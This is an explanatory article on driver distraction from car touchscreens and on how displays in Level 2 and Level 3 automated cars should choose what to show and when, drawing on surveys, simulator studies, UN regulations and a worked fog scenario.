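The studies that attracted the most attention in October 2026 were about touchscreens. Abendzeitung's *Gefährlicher als Alkohol am Steuer?* describes an Allianz survey of 1,200 German drivers, in which 77% believed that the growing digitalisation of cars increases the risk of distraction and 70% preferred conventional switches and buttons. 4troxoi, a Greek motoring magazine, adds that 39% remembered at least one dangerous situation in the past three years caused by using a touchscreen while driving. The Allianz Center for Technology's *Topics at AZT* (2026) summarises the international version of the survey, in which 79% of respondents in nine countries thought that in-car technology had made distraction worse.

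All of these figures are self-reports. They show that drivers feel more distracted, and 4troxoi points out that the dangerous moments are personal experiences rather than proven causes of accidents. "Technology" is also a broad term, so a person who agrees that it distracts may be thinking of a music menu, a speed-limit chime or a phone.

In a 2022 Allianz study, 53% of people who had a touchscreen said it had occupied them for some time or irritated them. The figure was 46% for the on-board computer and its menus, 39% for voice control, and 25% for driver aids, where complaints included difficulty switching functions off. Touchscreens bothered about twice as large a share of their users as driver aids did, although people may use touchscreens more often.

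Measurements support the complaint about touchscreens. Heute's *Handy-User fahren sogar schlechter als Betrunkene* reports Allianz's estimate that changing the radio station took two to three seconds in a typical mid-range car of the mid-2000s, whereas a comparable new model may require five to ten seconds of looking at the screen. The Allianz Center for Technology also ran driving tests with two electric cars, and drivers doing the same task looked away from the road for up to 25% less time in the better-designed one. Allianz's German-language press release, *Ablenkung verursacht mindestens jeden dritten Verkehrsunfall* (2026), gives the difference once as 25% less and once as 25% more. These figures are not equivalent, because 25% less time in one car means 33% more in the other.

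Three other tests point the same way:

- The Swedish magazine *Vi Bilägare* timed everyday tasks such as changing the radio station and turning on the seat heating in 12 cars in 2022. Kurier's *Studien* reports 10 seconds for a 2005 Volvo with physical buttons and 44.9 seconds for the slowest modern car.
- In a Norwegian study by the research institute SINTEF and Nord University, which Kurier also describes, drivers spent an average of 16 seconds not looking at the road while entering a destination, and 10 seconds while choosing a song.
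- The German testing company DEKRA gave 80 people tasks such as switching on the wipers in two generations of the same model, built in 2012 and 2022. According to Firmenauto's *Digitalisierung*, they needed more time in the newer car for every task on average, and for some more than twice as long.

Kurier writes that a car at 110 km/h travels more than 1,300 metres while the driver enters a destination. That distance fits the car in which tasks took longest in the Swedish test. In 16 seconds, a car would travel about 490 metres at that speed. The 16 seconds are also probably a total over many glances, which is less dangerous than one long stare. According to the Allianz Center for Technology, accident risk rises significantly when a glance lasts more than two seconds. DEKRA's cars were stationary, so its test measured how long people took to find a control, not how the search affected their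 driving.

According to 4troxoi, the German insurers' accident research unit, the UDV, had 130 experienced drivers do various tasks in a driving simulator using a touchscreen, steering-wheel buttons or voice control, and measured how much the extra tasks impaired their driving. In Rhein-Zeitung's *Sprechen, touchen, drücken*, the UDV says voice control distracts least for complicated tasks such as phoning or navigation, provided it understands natural speech and dialects, even with the radio on. If it misunderstands them, drivers are likely to go back to the touchscreen, which the UDV considers second best for such tasks. The UDV recommends that indicators, wipers, lights and hazard lights have physical controls that drivers can find by touch.

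This ranking concerns commands drivers give the car. It does not imply that the car should speak all its own messages, because drivers choose when to ask for a phone number but not when an announcement interrupts them.

Allianz and the company cogniBIT developed a computer model of drivers using records of where people looked in real cars. When the vehicle ahead braked hard on a motorway, 18.2% of attentive simulated drivers crashed, compared with 54.3% of distracted ones. When a child stepped into the road, 3.9% of attentive drivers and 11.2% of distracted ones crashed. No person drove in these scenarios, so the accuracy of the results depends on the model's assumptions about how people look and react.

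Allianz concludes that distraction causes or contributes to at least a third of accidents, whereas Abendzeitung reports that the police attribute about 1.5% to it. The police figure is almost certainly too low, because officers can rarely prove where a driver was looking. The Allianz estimate draws on a model and about seventy earlier studies. It covers phones and every other kind of distraction, so it does not measure the share of accidents that touchscreens cause, let alone the share that involves messages from automated driving.

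In manual driving, someone who searches a touchscreen menu for too long may feel the car wander and look up. That cue is missing when a Level 2 system steers the car. The touchscreen studies tested manual drivers, so they don't measure how much longer people keep searching without it.

### What the rules require the car to tell the driver

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. The car must show whether the system is active. When it asks the driver to take over, it must display a picture of hands and a steering wheel, add a sound or vibration, and make the request more insistent within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds from the start of the request before it starts bringing itself to a safe stop. Like the extra text in the Delft study, the picture shows the driver what to do, but it takes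 less reading.

UN Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 assistance, focuses mainly on driver inattention. It requires the car to monitor the driver and issue warnings when they disengage from the task. Level 3 drivers have a different role, so the regulation for those systems requires the car to alert them when they need to take over.

Regulation 157 also requires the car, when a takeover request begins, to stop any entertainment that its own screens offered during automated driving. This clears the display just when the drivers in Cai and colleagues' study looked at their tablet most. The rule does not affect a phone or book in the driver's hands, or other warnings that may sound at the same time.

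Euro NCAP, the European programme that gives new cars safety ratings, concentrates on how easily drivers can reach controls. Car makers do not have to follow it, but a good rating helps sell cars. The Allianz Center for Technology notes that the programme already rewards designs that give direct access to important functions instead of placing them in menus. Auto-Medienportal (2026) describes requirements of this kind, with some functions on physical controls and others no more than one or two menu levels away. Limiting menu depth makes settings quicker to find, but it does not restrict how many warnings and explanations the car may add.

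None of these provisions limits the total amount of information. Each covers one kind of message or control, so a car can satisfy all of them while a lane warning, a speed warning and an attention reminder sound within the same few seconds.

Germany's road traffic regulations place a limit on the driver, who may take only a "short" glance at a built-in device while driving. In a survey reported by Cash.Online, fewer than half of respondents knew this wording, and 29% thought they could look for as long as the task required. If changing the radio station takes ten seconds, a driver can obey the law only by splitting the task into several glances or leaving the radio alone.

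## Choosing what to show, and when

The rules do not limit how much a car may show, so designers have to decide. They can remove everything and put back only what drivers turn out to need. They can also keep more information available and either adapt it to the driver and the road or let drivers choose what to see.

### Taking information away

Kindelsberger, Fridman and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Toward Minimalism in Vehicle HMI*, argue that designers should start with an empty display and ask "why?" about each item they want to add. They tested the idea on speed in an online survey of 170 people, 87.6% of whom chose speed as the information they used most while driving. In the same survey, 98% preferred a dashboard with instruments behind the wheel to one with only a central screen, and 91% did not think the instruments distracted them.

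The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) researchers then tested whether people could judge speed without a display. They collected 22,950 guesses from 1,038 people, who watched four-second videos filmed from a driver's viewpoint at speeds from 0 to 80 mph. Overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, leaving an average error close to zero. Ignoring direction, guesses were off by an average of 7.8 mph among the 960 people who saw 17 videos each, and by 7.3 mph among the 78 who saw 85.

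| Actual speed | Average guess (960 people) |
|---|---|
| 5 mph | 7 mph |
| 20 mph | 25 mph |
| 50 mph | 53 mph |
| 65 mph | 62 mph |
| 80 mph | 65 mph |

Drivers who guessed their speed would tend to go too slowly in town and too fast on a motorway, where someone aiming for 65 mph might be doing 80. Kindelsberger and colleagues therefore suggest hiding the speed only when the car is moving slowly.

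Even at low speeds, the test probably made people look more accurate than they would be without a speedometer. The researchers revealed the true speed after every guess, so participants could correct themselves. They also excluded a quarter of the 1,280 participants in the larger experiment, partly for making large errors. Every true speed was a multiple of five, which an observant participant could have noticed. But real drivers can also hear the engine and feel the car move. The researchers say the results need checking on the road.

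The study gives designers a reason to doubt requests for information, because people may insist on a speed readout they could partly do without. But speed is unusual because drivers can judge it from the passing road. They cannot tell by looking through the windscreen which mode the car is in or whether it has detected a stationary vehicle.

Drivers also cannot ask for information they don't notice is missing. For example, a driver who wrongly expects the car to return to Level 2 after a takeover, as two did in Kim's road study, has no reason to look for a mode display. Removing information and waiting for complaints can therefore give the wrong answer about what drivers need. If researchers removed the message "Steering may stop in fog" during a week of clear weather, nobody would miss it.

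Evidence from outside driving suggests that showing people how automation works can help them use it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis, or pooled analysis of earlier experiments, by Sargent and colleagues. More transparency, meaning more information about how an automated system works or reaches its advice, had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and it improved situation awareness. However, people also depended more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

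Liu (2024) points out in *Transparency Assessment of Automated Vehicle Human-Machine Interface* that more information does not always improve understanding. Liu describes an experiment by Schraagen and colleagues in which a more transparent navigation display for an automated car increased trust and acceptance but reduced situation awareness. Liu therefore proposes measuring what people understand and how long they take to feel that they understand it. By that standard, adding an icon that nobody can interpret does not make a display more transparent.

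### Adapting to the driver and the road

An adaptive interface automatically changes what it shows, so it could explain more on a quiet road and less in heavy traffic. A display that never changes cannot follow both of these two recommendations from Cai and colleagues: adding explanations of what the car is doing and why, and showing only the most critical information when driving is demanding.

What the car shows could also depend on the driver's state. *From Driver to Supervisor* (2023) used brain recordings to compare levels of automation, and the results suggest that drivers at Levels 2 and 3 are less attentive to their surroundings than manual drivers. The paper argues that interfaces should respond to the driver's state.

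*Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to fit takeover requests to the driver and the road. In one simulator experiment, 29 people typed city names or searched for a letter on a tablet until an icon signaled them to take over, seven seconds before a collision. The icon appeared either head-up, in the driver's line of sight to the road, or head-down, on another tablet 30 cm to the right of the steering wheel.

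Drivers missed 15 head-down requests but only 3 head-up ones. When they responded, their average times were similar, at 2.78 and 2.59 seconds. Gomaa and colleagues then used gaze patterns to sort the drivers into two groups. The 14 who watched the road more missed 4 requests, and the 15 who were more absorbed in their task missed 14, 12 of them head-down.

Drivers who watched the road responded equally fast to either display, in about 2.75 seconds. Showing every request on the windscreen would therefore have suited both them and the absorbed drivers, and the car would not have had to work out who was absorbed.

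The type of road made more difference. If each missed request counts as a seven-second response, drivers responded about 0.75 seconds sooner to the head-up icon in slow city driving. On faster rural roads they responded about 0.4 seconds later, but that difference was not reliable.

In the other experiment, a sound and a countdown gave 37 people 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice that the car would hand back control, with no hazard ahead. Questionnaire ratings of workload differed with the amount of notice and the surroundings, but the workload measure from brain recordings showed no reliable effect of either. This is a problem for an interface that adapts to workload, because it would need a signal the car can measure during the drive.

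Gomaa and colleagues propose longer time budgets and head-up requests for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and head-down requests for hazards in simple ones. The head-down advice is hard to reconcile with their display experiment, in which every takeover involved a hazard and the head-up icon helped most in the city, which they had classed as the simpler setting. They compared only fixed warnings, so the benefit of adapting warnings by these rules is unknown.

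A driver's experience changes more slowly than their attention, so it may be easier for a car to track. In *Designing an Adaptive Interface*, Ulahannan, Jennings and colleagues (2020) had 17 people sit through an uneventful simulated commute in an automated car for 26 minutes a day on five consecutive days. A tablet showed nine icons, and eye-tracking glasses recorded which ones people looked at. The researchers left out speed because the law already requires cars to display it.

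People looked at reliably different information on the last day of one study than on the first. With experience, they became less interested in what the car would do next and more interested in confirming that it was working competently. In *Using Glance Behaviour to Inform the Design of Adaptive HMI*, 27 people completed nine drives over three days, and the information they used also changed with experience.

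A car could therefore emphasise its next manoeuvre for a new owner and later give more space to what it has detected. But people who repeat a commute also learn the route, which may be why they stopped checking what came next. On an unfamiliar road, they might need to see the next manoeuvre again. Eye tracking records what people look at, which may not be what they need to supervise the car.

### How an adaptive display can go wrong

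A car's estimate of its driver's attention can be wrong. In Victor and colleagues' test-track study, drivers crashed while looking straight at the obstacle, and a gaze-tracking camera would probably have classed them as attentive.

Suppose a car withholds a hazard message when it judges that the driver has already noticed the hazard. Over 1,000 hazards, the driver notices 800, and the car's judgement is correct nine times out of ten. The car then shows 80 needless messages instead of 800, but withholds 20 that the driver needed. If withholding a needed message does 50 times as much harm as showing a needless one, the total harm is

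always showing the message: 800 × 1 = 800

adapting to the driver: 80 × 1 + 20 × 50 = 1,080

With these invented figures, adapting is better only if withholding a needed message is less than 36 times as harmful as showing a needless one. Letting the car add emphasis is safer than letting it remove warnings. If it adds a seat vibration because it wrongly detects that the driver is looking at a phone, the vibration causes some annoyance but doesn't hide any warnings.

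Drivers also have to learn what the changes mean. *A discrete-event simulation model for driver performance assessment* (2020) warns that automation that changes its own level makes the interface more complex. This may increase drivers' workload and the time they spend looking away from the road, especially while the level is changing.

An adaptive display can cause similar problems even when the level stays the same. If an icon moves, the driver has to search for it. If it disappears, the driver may not know whether the road is clear or a sensor has failed. If emergencies have their own layout, the driver may also be seeing it for the first time. Keeping every item in a fixed place and changing only its size or brightness would avoid many of these problems.

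### Letting drivers choose

In an adaptable interface, the user decides what to show. Ulahannan and colleagues say this is simpler and less likely to confuse people than automatic changes, but also cite evidence that users may not be the best judges of what they need.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested such a choice by adapting the uncrewed-vehicle task from *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. In the first of two experiments, 73 students completed 150 missions, and the computer's advice on which vehicle to send was right 80% of the time.

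On 50 missions, the students saw only how heavily the computer weighted travel time, fuel use and the risk of discovery. On another 50, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each and how it had calculated the scores. On the remaining 50, they chose between the two displays for each mission.

Participants used the computer's advice no better when they could choose the display than when it was fixed. The researchers had expected choice to help, because people who ask for information might study it more carefully. Across both experiments, participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions, and more often when a mission seemed difficult.

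The fuller display itself made decisions faster but not more accurate, which differs from the group's 2024 result. When the researchers combined all their experiments with this task, more transparency improved accuracy and reduced workload. The combined result is better evidence about the fuller display than either experiment alone, but it doesn't show that letting people choose helps.

Participants also did not ask for the fuller display more often when a mistake would cost them more. They stood to lose only part of a small bonus, so drivers facing a possible crash might behave differently. But Liu cites Beggiato and colleagues' finding that people who trust an automated system more tend to want less information from it. A driver who trusts the system too much might therefore switch off the messages most likely to correct that trust. Designers could let drivers turn off landmarks and arrival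 times, but keep the mode display and safety warnings permanently on.

### Showing how long the automation will last

A display can also give drivers the facts they need to plan and leave them free to choose what they do. In a dissertation at the Technical University of Munich, Danner studied how a Level 3 car should show when automation is available and for how long. He mainly measured ease of use, acceptance, workload and planning, so the results do not show whether the displays make takeovers safer.

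In one simulator experiment, 33 people tried to finish as many short videos as possible during automated driving. Automation was available six times in each drive, sometimes too briefly for any video. Danner counted a decision as purposeful if the driver switched the automation on when a video would fit, or left it off when none would.

With the plain message "Automation available", 44% of decisions were purposeful. Adding the duration in minutes and seconds raised this to 74%, and a version that also had friendlier wording reached 82%, although the two versions with the duration did not differ reliably. Drivers who saw the plain message did slightly worse than if they had switched the automation on every time, which would have scored about 50%. The score assumes that people only want automation to finish a video, so a driver who switched it on to rest for 40 seconds would have counted as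 making a mistake.

Another experiment tested an overview of every automated stretch on the route. Danner analysed data from 53 drivers, who each spent 52 minutes in the simulator, including 34 minutes of automated driving, and earned points for tasks such as reading emails. All the drivers could see how long the current stretch would last. Those who could also see the later stretches averaged 269 points, compared with 226 for the others, and the workload they reported was not reliably different. Danner gives a *p*-value below 0.01 for the difference in points, but the averages and spreads he reports suggest a value nearer 0.03, even for a one-sided test, so the evidence is weaker than it appears.

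Showing how certain the estimate of the remaining time was did not help. Thirty-two people used a display that showed this certainty with bars like those for phone reception. The estimate sometimes jumped, for instance from five minutes to two. The bars made no reliable difference to acceptance, ease of use or frustration, and about two-thirds of participants preferred the display without them. Danner suggests that the bars were of little use because they did not show whether the estimate would change.

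In a further study of 34 people, participants better understood why the automation was unavailable when the display gave the reason, but they did not rate the car as more acceptable or easier to use. Danner therefore stopped showing the reason permanently behind the steering wheel. In his final design, it appears there only when the driver tries to switch on unavailable automation, and otherwise stays on the central screen. This would have helped the drivers in Kim's study who could not tell why Level 3 would not start.

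### Eight messages on the way into fog

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 100 km/h in the left lane of a two-lane road. Its map shows that the lane closes in 1.5 km, or 54 seconds. Fog begins in 600 metres, or 22 seconds, and reduces visibility to 100 metres. The car can't change lanes by itself, and its automatic steering may stop in the fog.

For each possible message, the designer can ask whether it would change what the driver should do, whether the driver can already see or feel what it reports, and whether the driver has time to use it.

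| Possible message | Changes what the driver should do? | Can the driver already see or feel it? | Time to use it? | Choice at Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lane closed ahead: move right" | Yes | No, and fog will hide the closure | Yes, 54 s | Keep, and announce it now |
| "Steering may stop in fog" | Yes, the driver should be ready to steer | The fog, but not the car's limit | Yes, 22 s | Delay by 10 s |
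| "Automation on" | Yes, if the mode changes | No | Yes | Keep as a silent icon |
| "Car is braking" | No | Yes | Very little | Drop |
| "Confidence 70%" | No, the driver must watch the road anyway | No | Yes | Drop |
| Outline of a car behind on the right | Yes, when changing lanes | Partly, in the mirrors | Yes | Delay until the driver indicates |
| "Automation available for 6 more minutes" | No, the driver must supervise throughout | No | Yes | Drop |
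| "Arrival 4 minutes later" | No | No | Yes | Delay until after the closure |

The interface announces the lane closure before the fog, although the fog is nearer, because changing lanes is easier in clear air. The five-word lane message takes two seconds to say at an ordinary speaking rate. "Lane closed ahead" would be shorter, but a driver might then expect the car to steer round the closure, as some drivers on the Volvo test track expected their car to steer round the garbage bag. The fog message follows ten seconds later, so the driver does not have to take in both at once and still has 12 seconds before reaching the fog.

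Dropping the confidence figure is the most debatable choice. The driver should be watching the road whether the figure is 70% or 95%, but may not be. If a low figure would make an inattentive driver look up, an unobtrusive light or vibration could do the same without giving the driver anything to read.

At Level 3 the driver may be reading and so miss many things that are visible through the windscreen. Suppose the car cannot drive itself in the fog and allows ten seconds for a takeover. It must request the takeover about 12 seconds from now, when it is 278 metres from the fog.

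| Possible message | Choice at Level 3 |
|---|---|
| "Lane closed ahead: move right" | Delay, then announce it just after the takeover tone |
| "Steering may stop in fog" | Drop, because the driver will be steering by then |
| "Automation on" | Keep, and clearly show the change to manual driving |
| "Car is braking" | Drop |
| "Confidence 70%" | Drop, because the car has to decide when to request a takeover |
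| Outline of a car behind on the right | Delay until the takeover request |
| "Automation available for 6 more minutes" | Keep, and correct the time as soon as the car learns of the fog |
| "Arrival 4 minutes later" | Delay until after the closure |

Showing the remaining time is useless at Level 2 but important at Level 3, because it can stop the driver from starting a long task. The outline of the other car appears sooner because a driver who has been reading hasn't been checking the mirrors. After the request to take over, the driver has 42 seconds before the car reaches the closure, which is enough time to take control and then look for a gap.

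Both plans depend on the car knowing about the closure. If the map is out of date, the driver of the Level 2 car may first see the cones from 100 metres away, 3.6 seconds before reaching them, which leaves no time for any of the eight messages. A driver who takes two seconds to start braking then has 44 metres left and needs to brake at 8.7 m/s² to stop before the cones, which may be impossible on a wet road.

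A ninth message, "Slow down for fog", would help more if the driver followed it before entering the fog. At 75 km/h, a driver with the same reaction time could stop within 100 metres by braking at 4 m/s². The car could also slow down by itself, and then the driver would not need the message.
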